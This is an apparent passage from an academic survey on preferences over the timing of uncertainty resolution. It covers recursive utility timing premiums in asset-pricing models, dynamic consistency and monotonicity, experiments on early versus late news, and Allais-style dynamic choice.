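| Long-run risk, constant volatility | 7.5 | 1.5 | 23% |
| Long-run risk, constant volatility | 10 | 1.5 | 29% |
| Long-run risk, changing volatility | 10 | 1.5 | 31% |
| Independent from month to month | 10 | 1.5 | 9.5% |
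| Rare disasters, constant probability (Barro) | 4 | 2 | 18% |
| Rare disasters, drifting probability (Wachter) | 3 | 1 | 42% |

For comparison, the investor in the second row would give up 56% of consumption to remove the risk altogether. A more general theory of risk aversion doesn't lower the timing premium either. When Epstein and colleagues used a theory that allows for Allais's choices, the premium with independent growth roughly doubled under one way of matching the parameters and rose much further under another.

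"How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?" considers two reasons why someone might give up a quarter of lifetime consumption to learn the outcome early. Early news might help with some decision that the model leaves out, but the paper treats that value as implausible without a concrete example of such a decision. Waiting might also cause anxiety. But an anxious person minds a risk more when the result is further away, and so becomes more willing to bear it as the date of the result approaches. Recursive utility rules out this form of dynamic inconsistency, so anxiety can't justify the premium.

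Epstein and colleagues conclude that premiums of 20–40% are implausible, but they admit that this is a subjective judgement based on introspection. They don't claim to have refuted the models. They recommend that economists check the implied timing premium when they choose parameters, as they already do for risk aversion, and look for more flexible preferences.

These numbers also warrant caution because a recursion with no last date can have more than one solution. Montrucchio and Stanca (2026) find two distinct utilities for Bansal and Yaron's consumption process with constant volatility and an EIS of 1 (*Uniqueness of Recursive Utility with Unbounded Consumption and Non-Expected Utility*). Epstein and colleagues derived their formula for this case by guessing a solution and verifying it, which does not rule out another.

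### Reasons to keep the calibrated models

The main argument for the calibrated models is that they fit the data. Bringing the EIS close to 1/RRA would shrink the timing premium, but with an RRA of 10 that requires an EIS of about 0.1. Bansal and Yaron point out that in their model an EIS below 1 makes the interest rate on safe assets too high or too volatile. Barro adds that an EIS below 1 would make share prices rise relative to dividends when the economy becomes more uncertain, when in fact they fall. Epstein and colleagues accept both points and say they know of no consumption process that fits the data well with an EIS below 1.

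One can also doubt the thought experiment, because nobody has ever had the chance to learn all their future consumption within a month, and people's guesses about what they would give up to do so may be unreliable. Epstein and colleagues reply that the question's starkness makes it easier to answer, since people needn't consider how they would use the information. Their alternative to introspection was to leave the parameter unchecked, which they thought was worse.

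A third defence accepts the timing premium in exchange for separate control of risk aversion and substitution. Epstein has long held this view. It is reasonable if the premium is a harmless by-product, but less so if the model explains share returns only because its investor hates waiting for news. Epstein and colleagues suggest the second case. In their account, small shocks can produce a large reward for holding shares because the investor penalises long-run risks more heavily for resolving late.

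### Aversion to persistence

Stanca disagrees with this account. He argues that the investor demands a high return because of correlation aversion, a dislike of good or bad outcomes that persist from one date to the next. Persistent risks give the investor early information, since today's outcome helps predict tomorrow's, but they also remove the chance that a good day will make up for a bad one.

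The agent whose RRA and EIS are both 2 shows how the two effects combine. Suppose it consumes either 16 or 1 on each of two days, Tuesday and Wednesday. If one coin tossed on Monday night decides both days, the agent values the gamble at 1.88. If the clerk instead tosses a separate coin for each day, both on Monday night, the value rises to 2.89, because there is now an even chance of one good and one bad day. If the clerk waits until Tuesday night to toss the second coin, the value falls to 2.35. The delay therefore makes the gamble worse, but the agent still prefers separate coins with the delay to a single coin that settles both days on Monday night.

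Stanca proves a general version of this for risk attitudes φ that produce a preference for early resolution whatever the discount factor. Agents with such a φ are correlation averse, for every discount factor and every utility of consumption, if and only if φ is concave and its relative risk aversion never falls as utility rises. Epstein–Zin utility meets this condition because its relative risk aversion is constant. The condition also limits how much an agent can value information that it can't use.

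On this view, the long-run risk model explains the high return on shares despite the investor's preference for early news. Shares do badly when long-term prospects worsen, which is when a correlation-averse investor most needs something to offset the loss. But raising RRA in Epstein–Zin utility also strengthens the preference for early news, which partly cancels the dislike of persistence. The model may therefore need a very high RRA to produce enough correlation aversion.

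This helps the defence only up to a point. Stanca also calculates a persistence premium, the share of consumption that the investor would give up to remove all persistence from consumption growth. With an EIS of 1, it is about 30% for an RRA of 7.5 and 40% for an RRA of 10. He finds these figures unreasonable too, and estimates from an experiment on correlation aversion that an RRA of about 1 would be realistic. His own proposal adds a parameter b to the risk attitude,

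φ(x) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × (x/(1 − γ) + b)^γ.

Epstein–Zin utility is the case b = 0. A larger b weakens the taste for early news, so the model can reproduce the measured correlation aversion with less risk aversion, although the separation is still partial.

### Consistency, timing neutrality and separation

Another response is to give up recursive utility. Kubler and colleagues list three properties economists want preferences to have: dynamic consistency, timing neutrality, and separate attitudes to time and risk. They show that no standard model has all three on a general set of options. Discounted expected utility lacks separation. Epstein–Zin utility is dynamically consistent and lets RRA and EIS be set separately, but the agent then generally cares about timing. Making the agent timing-neutral would require a linear aggregator, which leads back to expected utility, where a single curve determines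 attitudes to both time and risk.

Dynamic ordinal certainty equivalent (DOCE) utility, a model that Larry Selden and Ingmar Stux proposed in 1978, has separation and timing neutrality but is not generally consistent. For each future date separately, the agent uses a risk utility V to find the certainty equivalent of consumption on that date, as seen from now. The agent then adds up the discounted utility of these sure amounts, using a time utility u. The result does not depend on when a coin lands.

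To see how this agent can change its mind, let u(c) = √c and V(c) = −1/c, with no discounting. The clerk tosses a coin on Monday night. After heads, the agent consumes 16 on Tuesday and 16 on Wednesday. After tails, it can have either 4 on both days or 10 on Tuesday followed by 1 on Wednesday.

On Monday, the agent calculates each day's certainty equivalent as the harmonic mean of the heads and tails amounts. If it plans to take (4, 4) after tails, both days have a certainty equivalent of 6.4, and the total utility is 2 × √6.4, or about 5.06. If it plans to take (10, 1), the certainty equivalents are 12.3 and 1.88, and the total is about 4.88. So it plans to take (4, 4). But on Tuesday after tails, no risk is left, so the agent compares √4 + √4 = 4 with √10 + √1, which is about 4.16, and takes (10, 1). Its choice changes because on Monday a Wednesday payment of 1 was a risk, which the agent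 strongly dislikes, while by Tuesday that payment only makes the sequence uneven, which the agent minds much less.

Because the agent evaluates each date separately, it also ignores correlation between outcomes at different dates, so it would be indifferent between the gambles with one coin and with two. Many people would find this indifference harder to accept than indifference to timing.

Kubler and colleagues prove that the conflict disappears in a standard saving and investment problem under two conditions. First, the agent's time and risk utilities must both be power functions or logarithms. Second, the best available portfolio on each date must have the same certainty equivalent return whatever has happened before, though this return can vary between dates. The second condition holds if the odds of returns on each date don't depend on earlier results. With power utility, the agent's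 best mix of assets and the fraction it saves don't depend on its wealth. So it invests in the proportions it had planned, whether earlier results were good or bad. The coin example breaks the second condition because (16, 16) stays level while (10, 1) shrinks.

Kubler and colleagues also showed in 2019 that agents with exponential utility need only a risk-free interest rate that does not vary at random. These agents hold the same amount of risky assets however rich they are, so they put any extra savings into the safe asset.

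Under the conditions for power utility, DOCE and Epstein–Zin agents with the same parameters make identical choices. The Epstein–Zin agent may still have a large timing premium, but early resolution is never an option in the investment problem. Kubler and colleagues find that the two models also imply the same asset returns when consumption growth is independent over time and has the same distribution at every date. Market data from such an economy therefore can't show whether investors care about timing. This result does not apply to the long-run risk model, where consumption growth is persistent.

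When the conditions fail, the welfare loss from inconsistency may still be small. In one calibrated example with relative risk aversion of 10, Kubler and colleagues estimate the loss at about 1% for an elasticity of intertemporal substitution (EIS) between 0.5 and 0.75, and about 4% for an EIS of 1.5. They warn against comparing these losses directly with timing premiums because the two sets of estimates assume different consumption and return processes.

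The conflict also depends on the assumption that past consumption does not affect preferences. Suppose an agent adds up the discounted utility of an entire sequence, applies a concave function to the total, and ranks lotteries by the expected value of the result. This agent is timing neutral, and it keeps to its plans if it continues to count what it has already consumed. The concave function can make it more averse to risk than to uneven consumption over time. But its attitude to future risks will then usually depend on its past consumption.

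### Monotone recursive preferences

Even dynamically consistent agents with Epstein–Zin utility can make choices that look like mistakes. Suppose an agent whose RRA and EIS are both 2 compares two plans that depend on the same coin toss tonight. Plan A gives 4 today and either 16 or 1 tomorrow. Plan B gives nothing today and either 35 or 8 tomorrow.

If the agent knew that the coin would land heads, it would prefer plan A's (4, 16) to plan B's (0, 35), since √4 + √16 = 6 and √35 is about 5.92. If it knew that the coin would land tails, it would still prefer plan A, with (4, 1) over (0, 8), since √4 + √1 = 3 and √8 is about 2.83. But without knowing the result, the agent values plan A at 2.84 and plan B at 3.26, so it chooses B.

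Monotonicity rules this out, because it requires an agent to prefer one plan to another if it gives a better sequence in every state of the world. *On Monotone Recursive Preferences* (Bommier, Kochov and Le Grand, 2017) describes all preferences over temporal lotteries with an infinite horizon that are both recursive and monotone. These include risk-sensitive preferences, which use an exponential φ, and Uzawa preferences, which have a variable discount factor, but not several of the models that Epstein, Zin and Weil proposed.

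The reason is that plan B moves utility from Tuesday to Wednesday. If it had paid 36 or 9, it would have moved exactly two units of √c whichever way the coin landed, leaving the agent equally well off in each state. A monotone agent must be indifferent to such a shift, so its certainty equivalent must rise by exactly two when every possible utility on Wednesday rises by two. Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2026), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, call this translation invariance and show that monotonicity and recursivity imply it even when the agent doesn't know the odds. Epstein–Zin utility generally violates it because the agent judges risks in proportion to its utility, and so is less averse to the same gamble when every possible utility on Wednesday is higher. A certainty equivalent of the form φ⁻¹(E[φ(V)]) is translation invariant only if φ is linear or exponential.

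Antoine Bommier and François Le Grand had reached a similar result in *A Robust Approach to Risk Aversion* (2014). Among Kreps–Porteus preferences that don't change with the date, only Uzawa and risk-sensitive preferences are monotone. In an earlier version, they also required that the preferences can be ranked by risk aversion, which leaves only the risk-sensitive ones.

One practical consequence of the restriction is that greater risk aversion always increases saving among agents with monotone recursive preferences and uncertain incomes, as Bommier and Le Grand (2019) prove in *Risk Aversion and Precautionary Savings in Dynamic Settings*. Someone who cares about living with uncertainty might object that monotonicity compares sequences as if the agent had known them from the start. But it is hard to see how this objection would justify choosing plan B, since the uncertainty in both plans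 resolves on the same night.

Monotonicity does not require timing neutrality. An early toss and a late toss can land differently, so neither contract has to be better in every state. As the earlier examples showed, Uzawa preferences are timing neutral, while risk-sensitive ones can favour early resolution. Monotonicity also does not keep the timing premium small. When the EIS is exactly 1, Epstein–Zin utility takes the risk-sensitive form and is monotone. Epstein and colleagues found their largest premium in this case, 42% in Wachter's disaster model.

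## Do people care when uncertainty is settled, and is it rational?

The investor in Bansal and Yaron's model would give up more than a quarter of lifetime consumption for early news that they cannot act on. It is hard to observe whether real people share this preference, because early news is usually useful. Economists call a preference for early news instrumental if it comes from the better choices the news allows, and intrinsic if it remains when nobody can act on the news.

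### Early news as a help with planning

In 1972 the economists Michael Spence and Richard Zeckhauser studied people who must decide how much to consume before they know their income. Suppose a woman has 8 on Tuesday, and a coin flip determines whether she earns 12 or nothing on Wednesday. She can save and borrow without interest. Her utility is ln(c₁) + ln(c₂), where c₁ and c₂ are her consumption on Tuesday and Wednesday. She maximises its expected value, so she is timing neutral about consumption.

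If she learns the result on Monday night, she spreads her money evenly, consuming 10 a day if the coin lands heads and 4 a day if it lands tails. Her expected utility is ½ × 2 ln 10 + ½ × 2 ln 4, or about 3.69. If she learns the result on Tuesday night, she has to choose c₁ without knowing it. Her best choice is 5, which leaves her with 15 or 3 on Wednesday and an expected utility of about 3.51.

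She values the coin as much as a certain Wednesday income of 4.65 if the news comes early, but only as much as 3.58 if it comes late. The whole difference comes from her choice of c₁. If a rule fixed c₁ at 5, she would consume 15 or 3 on Wednesday no matter when she learned the result, and she would not care about the timing.

Kreps and Porteus took up such cases in a second paper of 1979, on what they called induced preferences. An induced preference ranks lotteries over income, although the agent ultimately wants consumption. Suppose an economist sees which income lotteries the woman chooses but not what she saves. With late news, she is indifferent between the coin and a certain income of 3.58. Independence then requires that an even chance of facing either one be just as good as each of them. But if she still doesn't know on Tuesday which of the two she faces, this mixture is worth only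 3.55 to her. She would consume 5.79 on Tuesday if she knew she had the certain income, and 5 if she knew she had the coin. Her best compromise is 5.29, which is too little for the certain income and too much for the coin.

The economist would conclude that she violates expected utility, even though her preferences over consumption satisfy every axiom. In general, her value for an income lottery with odds p(y) is

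V(p) = max over c₁ of Σ p(y)[ln(c₁) + ln(8 + y − c₁)].

For a fixed c₁, the sum is linear in the odds, so a mixture of two lotteries is worth the average of the two. When she can choose c₁, the average uses the best c₁ for each lottery, but she must choose a single c₁ for the mixture. The mixture is therefore never worth more than the average and is usually worth less. The violation disappears if she learns her income before Tuesday, because she can then choose c₁ to suit it.

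The private choice of θ that produced the aggregator W(v) = v² works the same way. An apparent taste for early news may reflect a decision that the modeller left out. This also creates a problem for experiments that pay subjects in money because, as Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017) point out in *Measuring Preferences Over the Temporal Resolution of Consumption Uncertainty*, money is income rather than consumption.

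### Why someone might want useless news

The simplest psychological explanation is anticipation. In 2001 the economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy proposed a theory in which feelings about the future are part of a person's present experience. Let f(p) be how a person feels on Tuesday when the chance of a good result on Wednesday is p. The curvature test applies to f as it did to W. If even a slim chance keeps her hopes up, f is concave and she prefers to wait. She wants to know sooner if anything short of certainty makes her anxious, because f is then convex. Unlike W, f describes a feeling that one could in principle measure.

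Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin (2009) based their theory on changes in belief. A person compares her new beliefs with her earlier ones, so good news feels like a gain and bad news like a loss, and losses hurt more than equal gains please. Suppose each rise of 0.1 in her chance of winning gives 0.1 units of pleasure and each equal fall gives 0.2 units of pain. If she learns the result of a fair coin all at once, her belief jumps from ½ to 1 or 0, with an expected effect of ½ × 0.5 − ½ × 1 = −0.25. If she first gets a hint that moves her belief to ¾ or ¼, the hint has an expected effect of −0.125 and the final result one of −0.1875, for a total of about −0.31. Piecemeal news is worse because her belief can rise and then fall back by the same amount, and the fall hurts more than the rise pleased her. Falk and Zimmermann (2016), in *Beliefs and Utility*, explain that Kőszegi and Rabin also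 give less weight to changes in belief that come long before consumption, so the theory predicts at least a weak preference for early news.

David Dillenberger (2010) derived a similar prediction from attitudes to risk. His agent doesn't mind whether a lottery resolves early or late, as long as it resolves all at once. The agent evaluates a lottery by working backwards, replacing each later stage with its certainty equivalent. If the agent puts extra value on certainty, as in Allais's examples, it values the lottery less at every stage that leaves some risk. It therefore prefers a single-stage lottery to one with many stages and the same odds.

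Other theories predict the opposite. Falk and Zimmermann describe one by Brunnermeier and Parker, in which people enjoy holding optimistic beliefs and put off news that would end them. In another, by Ely, Frankel and Kamenica, people enjoy suspense and so like to get news a little at a time.

Finally, the person may be saving herself the effort of thinking. Ergin and Sarver illustrate this with a student ranking two schools, a and b. She has priority at a, and another student has priority at b. If the other student ranks b first, the first student gets a whatever she writes down. If the other student ranks a first, the first student can get whichever school she prefers. Ranking honestly is her best strategy in either case, so in standard theory she has no reason to see the other student's ranking before submitting her own.

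Now suppose she doesn't yet know which school suits her. The right school is worth 1 to her and the wrong one 0, each school is equally likely to be right, and finding out takes effort that lowers her payoff by 0.2. Her ranking matters with probability ½. If she sees the other student's ranking first, she makes the effort only when her own ranking matters, and expects ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.65. If she doesn't, her best plan is to make the effort anyway, which gives ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.55. An observer who sees her submitted ranking but not her effort could wrongly attribute her wish to see the other ranking first to an intrinsic taste for early news.

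Ergin and Sarver show how to distinguish Kreps–Porteus preferences from a wish to avoid needless effort. A student with only that wish gains nothing if the school authority runs the same procedure a month earlier, whereas a student with Kreps–Porteus preferences might. The effort-avoiding student also stops preferring early news when she has no choice left to make. Subjects in the main experiments on timing have no later choice that depends on the news, so a wish to avoid this kind of effort can't explain what they do, though mental preparation still could.

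### Experiments on the timing of news

Economists have run experiments on when people want uncertainty to be settled since at least the 1990s. In most of them, chance has already decided the outcome and the subject chooses only when to learn it.

Masatlioglu, Orhun and Raymond, in *Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness*, recruited 700 people at the University of Michigan. An experimenter rolled a die and covered it with a cup. Each subject had an even chance of having won $10 and would see the die about 30 minutes later. While they waited, subjects chose between two clues from a computer that had the result. The pair of clues varied by group, and in several groups one clue was uninformative.

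| Clue offered against a worthless one | Share who took it | Average premium |
|---|---|---|
| The full result | 70% | 7.6 cents |
| Good news is rare but certain | 87% | 24.2 cents |
| Bad news is rare but certain | 72% | 11.3 cents |
| Correct 79% of the time either way | 81% | 16.3 cents |

The premium is the payment for which subjects would switch to the other clue, and it is negative for those who chose the worthless one. In the second row, winners got good news half the time and losers never did, so subjects who got good news were certain to win, and those who didn't still had a one-in-three chance of winning. Masatlioglu and colleagues call such a clue positively skewed. When subjects had to choose between equally informative clues, one positively skewed and one negatively skewed, 67% to 79% chose the positively skewed one.

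These figures don't fit the simplest Kreps–Porteus agents. An agent with a convex aggregator W takes any clue, and one with a concave W takes none. A population made up of the two would therefore take the full result and the skewed clue equally often, but subjects took the skewed clue more often, by 87% to 70%. Some people apparently want the clue but not the full result. If we write W(p) for the value of a chance p of having won, their choices require

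W(½) > ½W(1) + ½W(0) and ¼W(1) + ¾W(⅓) > W(½).

The first inequality rules out a convex W, and the second rules out a concave one. Both can hold only if W is concave at low chances of winning and convex at higher ones. A person with this W dislikes finding out for certain that she has lost.

In a second experiment, Masatlioglu and colleagues gave 250 people several choices each. This time 78% preferred the full result to none. Of those who refused it, 54 were offered a choice between a positively skewed clue and a less informative symmetric one. The skewed clue was chosen by 56%, which is weak evidence on its own because the group was so small. Gauriot, Liu and colleagues (2024) reproduced the results from the original data in *A Computational Reproduction of "Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness"* and confirmed them with other statistical tests, but did not add new subjects.

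The prize was money, so subjects might have wanted to know early in order to plan their spending, although few plans seem possible with $10 in half an hour. Falk and Zimmermann avoided this problem by using electric shocks. Their 376 subjects at the University of Bonn took part in several versions of the experiment. In the main ones, a subject picked five of ten sealed envelopes, and the coloured cards inside determined whether he would receive 30 painful but harmless shocks, starting 15 minutes later. He could have the experimenter open the envelopes immediately or after 12 minutes. Of the 92 subjects who faced this choice with nothing else to do, 76% wanted to know immediately. The chance of shocks, which was below 1%, exactly 50% or above 99%, made no detectable difference.

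Falk and Zimmermann then gave some subjects a paid general-knowledge quiz to work on during the wait. Only about 48% of them wanted the news immediately, compared with 80% of a control group that had to sit facing the shock device. Early news is probably less attractive to people who can stop thinking about the shocks. A dislike of being interrupted is a less likely explanation, because the quiz did not reduce the demand for early news when the news was about a small money prize instead of shocks.

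Of another 93 subjects, about 90% chose to see all five cards immediately rather than one every three minutes. Since the slow method also delays the news, some may just have wanted to know sooner. But the share is significantly higher than the 76% who preferred early to late news, which suggests a separate dislike of piecemeal news, as Kőszegi and Rabin's theory predicts.

This last result does not appear in every experiment. Zimmermann found no dislike of piecemeal news in an earlier experiment with money. *Preferences over timing of uncertainty under risk and ambiguity* (Zarate-Pina, 2021) reports that most students in an online experiment strictly disliked gradual resolution when they knew the odds, but most preferred it when they did not know the odds and a win was unlikely. *The Resolution of Uncertainty in the Value and Probability Domains* (Lee, Ngangoue and Schotter, 2024) reports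 that most subjects chose to learn an unknown amount of money gradually but an unknown probability all at once. In the Kreps–Porteus theory, it should not matter whether the unknown is an amount or a probability. Lee and colleagues suggest that people care about the process of taking in information as well as what they believe at each date.

In *Preferences for the resolution of uncertainty and the timing of information*, Nielsen found that subjects facing a compound lottery whose outcome was not yet determined preferred to delay its resolution, while other subjects preferred to learn sooner about an outcome that was already fixed. Both groups were willing to pay for what they preferred. Suppose the clerk in the Early contract tosses the coin in secret on Sunday and reveals the result on Monday night. To the agent, this is the same temporal lottery as a toss on Monday night, so an agent that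 ranks temporal lotteries has to treat the two alike. Nielsen's subjects apparently did not, so experiments in which the outcome is already fixed may tell us little about how people feel when the coin has yet to be tossed.

### An experiment on consumption risk

Recursive utility is about the timing of consumption risk. Neither a money prize nor an outcome already sealed in an envelope reproduces that risk, so Meissner and Pfeiffer designed an experiment to do so, with 61 participants, mostly students, in Berlin. Each participant came to the laboratory three times, with gaps of one week and four weeks. On the second and third visits, participants divided 90 minutes between watching YouTube, which served as consumption, and a deliberately dull task of dragging sliders across a screen.

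Meissner and Pfeiffer had subjects choose when to learn how much work they would have to do. A coin toss decided whether a subject would drag sliders for 5 or 85 minutes on the third visit. The subject could toss the coin on the first visit or five weeks later, just before the work began. The early toss always came with 40 minutes of sliders on the second visit. Meissner and Pfeiffer varied the amount of work that came with the late toss to find the point at which each subject switched options. The timing premium is the share of expected YouTube time that a subject would give up for the early toss.

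The average premium was 4.5%, or about four minutes of YouTube, but the median was zero. About 59% of subjects were close to indifferent, with premiums below 2%. Another 26% had premiums between 2% and 10%, and 15% had larger ones, including two people who would have given up more than a third of their viewing time. Nobody had a strong preference for the late toss. Meissner and Pfeiffer note that a few subjects may have found it practically useful to know their schedule, so these figures may be too high.

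These premiums are much smaller than the 20–40% in the calibrated models, but the comparison isn't a fair test because the students faced only a dull hour and a half, while the investor in those models faces persistent risks to a lifetime of consumption.

Meissner and Pfeiffer also separately measured each subject's risk aversion, discounting and willingness to shift consumption between dates, and used these to calculate the premium that Epstein–Zin utility predicts the subject would pay for an early toss. For the group as a whole, relative risk aversion and 1/EIS were almost equal, so the theory correctly predicted that a typical subject would be indifferent to timing. But it did not predict which individuals would pay for an early toss. Predicted and measured premiums showed no significant correlation in the 2017 version of the study, and the published version, *Measuring preferences over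 the temporal resolution of consumption uncertainty* (2022), reports a negative one. Noisy measurements could hide a positive correlation, but they would not normally make it negative. So even if some people care about timing, an economist can't safely infer how much from their attitudes to risk and saving.

### Harold Zuercher's buses

In *Did Harold Zuercher Have Time-Separable Preferences?*, Lu, Luo and colleagues (2024) used one man's decisions at work to test whether he cared when uncertainty was settled. Zuercher managed maintenance for a fleet of buses, and the economist John Rust made Zuercher's records famous in 1987. Each month, Zuercher could replace a bus's engine at a large fixed cost, or keep it and pay maintenance costs that rose with its mileage. Rust assumed that Zuercher was risk neutral and added up discounted costs, which implies that he was timing neutral.

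Lu and colleagues allow for risk aversion and for revenue that grows with the miles a bus drives. They use a version of Epstein–Zin utility built from exponential functions because payoffs can be negative. In their account, a new engine settles uncertainty about future failures earlier than an old one does. The model has one parameter for risk and another for variation over time. If the two are equal, preferences are time-separable, meaning that utility is a sum over dates and the timing of news does not matter. If the time parameter is larger, the manager prefers late resolution.

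Lu and colleagues estimate a risk parameter of 0.10 and a time parameter of 0.56, which points to a preference for late resolution, but the evidence is weak. The more general model fits the data only slightly better, and a test rejects time-separability at the 10% level but not at the usual 5% level (p = 0.097). The standard error of the risk parameter is 0.51, larger than the gap between the two estimates. Lu and colleagues also assume a monthly discount factor of 0.9, so a payoff a year away is worth about 28% as much as the same payoff today.

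The choice of model greatly affects other estimates. The maintenance cost per mile is about three times as high in the general model as in the time-separable one. The sure monthly payment that would be as good as an uncertain mileage is $120 in one model and $61.60 in the other, but Lu and colleagues attribute the higher figure to the general model in their introduction and to the time-separable one in their results.

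Zuercher never chose between an early and a late toss, so his preference about timing is inferred from the shape of a utility function. If the model gets the costs wrong, a flexible utility function may fit that error, which would then look like a preference for late resolution.

### A mistake or a taste?

A student who gives up four minutes of YouTube on her second visit for an early toss gets the same odds for her third. A critic can fairly say that she gave up the time for nothing. She may be following a habit of seeking early news that helps her when the news is useful but has no point here.

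The obvious reply is that, in return, she gets five weeks of knowing what is coming. If uncertainty bothers her, those weeks are better than they would be with a late toss, and a description that lists only minutes of YouTube leaves this out. If we add each day's worry or calm to the description of a trajectory, her two options no longer give the same odds over trajectories, and she can prefer the early toss even under expected utility theory.

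This defence needs some independent evidence that the feeling exists, because otherwise one could excuse any choice by adding a suitable feeling to the outcome. Falk and Zimmermann's quiz provides some, since it changed the demand for news about shocks, which people dread, but not for news about a small prize. Nielsen's result is harder to defend this way. Waiting for a coin toss may well feel different from waiting to see a coin that has already landed, but someone who wants to delay one and hurry the other should be able to say why the difference is worth money.

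Arguments from exploitation don't show that timing preferences in general are irrational. An agent with Kreps–Porteus preferences pays once for early news, gets it, and has no reason to trade back, unlike an agent with intransitive preferences. It also sticks to its plans. Someone whose preference depends on how the choice is worded is more vulnerable, because a trader could charge her to delay a result, describe the result differently, and charge her again to speed it up. Nielsen's treatments do not by themselves show that one person would pay both times.

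A preference about when to learn something can also conflict with a person's other goals. Falk and Zimmermann mention that many people at risk of Huntington's disease choose not to get tested, even though a result could help them plan their lives. That choice may be rational, since someone may value years without the knowledge more than better plans. Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest offering such people a positively skewed test alongside a fully informative one, so that those who would refuse the full result can still learn something.

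If the case for an intrinsic preference rests on feelings, the premium should be no larger than those feelings justify. This supports Epstein and colleagues' judgement that the premiums in the calibrated models are implausible, but it does not count against a student who would give up four minutes of YouTube. It also makes the preference harder to defend in an organisation, because a bus company gains nothing from not knowing when its engines will fail, whereas a patient who puts off a diagnosis may get some good months.

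## Can an agent reject expected utility and still follow its own plans?

An agent with Kreps–Porteus preferences can care about when uncertainty resolves and still follow its plans. But it obeys independence whenever two lotteries resolve on the same date, while many people violate independence even then. The choices Allais posed in 1953 show this with a single draw from 100 numbered tickets.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
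|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A over B, since A carries no risk, but D over C, since a 10% chance of $5 million looks better than an 11% chance of $1 million. No utility function u is consistent with both choices under expected utility. Tickets 12–100 pay the same under A and B, so they cancel out, and choosing A means 0.11u($1 million) is greater than 0.10u($5 million) + 0.01u(0). These tickets also pay the same under C and D, so choosing D means the reverse inequality holds.

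### The Allais choices in two stages

In 1968 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa split the draw into two stages, as Lotito recounts in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*. In both decision trees, a clerk first announces whether the ticket is numbered 12–100. If it is, the agent gets $1 million in the first tree and nothing in the second. If it isn't, the agent chooses between $1 million for sure and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. Planning to take the million gives the same odds as A in the first tree and C in the second, while planning to take the gamble gives the same odds as B and D.

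Consider an agent for which nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 100 and $5 million a utility of 120. It values a lottery at 80% of its expected utility plus 20% of the utility of the worst prize it might bring. (This rule breaks continuity as well as independence, but it keeps the arithmetic short.)

| What the agent evaluates | Take the million | Take the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| First tree, before the announcement | 100 | 80.8 |
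| Second tree, before the announcement | 8.8 | 9.6 |
| Either tree, once the ticket is known to be 1–11 | 100 | 87.3 |

In the second tree, the agent plans to take the gamble. But if the clerk announces that the ticket is between 1 and 11, the agent takes the million. An agent that preferred the gamble at that point would instead abandon its plan in the first tree. The remaining choice is the same in both trees, so anyone with Allais's preferences who looks only at what can still happen must abandon one of the two plans.

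### Three assumptions that force independence

The argument combines reduction of compound lotteries and dynamic consistency with a new assumption, consequentialism, under which the agent ignores, at each choice, branches that can no longer occur.

Together, they imply independence for every lottery, not just Allais's. Take any lotteries L, M and N and any probability p above 0. Build a tree in which the agent gets N with probability 1 − p, and otherwise reaches a choice between L and M. By reduction, the plan to choose L is as good as pL + (1 − p)N, and the plan to choose M is as good as pM + (1 − p)N. By consequentialism, an agent that reaches the choice ranks L and M as if N had never been possible. By dynamic consistency, it ranks the two plans in the same order at the start as at the choice. So

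L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N,

which is independence. If the agent's preferences are also complete, transitive and continuous, it maximises expected utility. Conversely, an expected utility maximiser that updates its odds in the standard way satisfies all three assumptions.

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, proved a similar result with a broader notion of consequentialism. He required that the shape of the tree not affect which consequences the agent chooses, a requirement that includes reduction, and that the agent behave the same way in a subtree as in the full tree. The agent's behaviour then reveals an ordering that satisfies independence. Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *Atemporal dynamic consistency and expected utility theory*, treated the assumptions separately. Their theorem does not require the stages to have dates, so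 it applies even if the clerk speaks a second before the agent chooses.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh rely on the same assumptions in their coin-toss argument for independence, because they infer what the agent should choose now from what it would choose after seeing the result. Someone who rejects independence must therefore say which of the three assumptions fails.

### Giving up reduction

Segal (1990), in *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom*, replaced reduction with the compound independence axiom. Under this axiom, replacing one of the lotteries that a compound lottery can lead to with a better one makes the compound lottery better. Reduction, compound independence and continuity together imply expected utility. But either reduction or compound independence alone is compatible with any preferences over single-draw lotteries, including Allais's. Segal cites evidence that people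 often violate reduction but seem to satisfy compound independence.

An agent of this kind works backwards. In the example, it values the gamble at 87.3, the utility of a certain prize of a little less than $1 million. It then replaces the gamble with this certainty equivalent when evaluating the first stage. In the second tree, the plan to gamble is now worth 0.8 × 0.11 × 87.3, or about 7.7, and the plan to take the million is still worth 8.8, so the agent plans to take the million and does so. It makes the same choice in the first tree, where taking the million is worth 100 and the plan to gamble is worth 96.3. It never abandons a plan, although it still chooses D over C when a single draw determines the outcome.

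The drawback is that the value this agent places on a gamble depends on how the draw is split into stages. A 10% chance of $5 million is worth 9.6 to the agent in one draw but only 7.7 in two stages. A gamble with lottery B's odds is worth 80.8 in one draw but 96.3 in two stages. In the single draw, the worst outcome is winning nothing, whereas the worst result of the first stage is a gamble worth 87.3. The agent therefore has no general preference for early or late news.

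The agent may also refuse free information. If it chooses between C and D before hearing anything, and then learns the final result all at once, it can have D, worth 9.6. If it hears the first announcement before choosing, it ends up with a plan worth 8.8. It would therefore pay the clerk to withhold the first announcement. An expected utility maximiser never pays to avoid information, because it can always ignore what it hears.

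Bradley and Stefánsson's *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* defends this response to Allais's choices. Someone might choose A to avoid risk, or to avoid the regret of ending up with nothing after turning down a certain million. Once they know that the ticket is one of 1–11, they can avoid both the risk and the regret by taking the million, whatever the other tickets would have paid. In the single-draw choice between C and D, they cannot guarantee a prize. The two situations differ in what the person will know when choosing, so it is reasonable to want different things in them.

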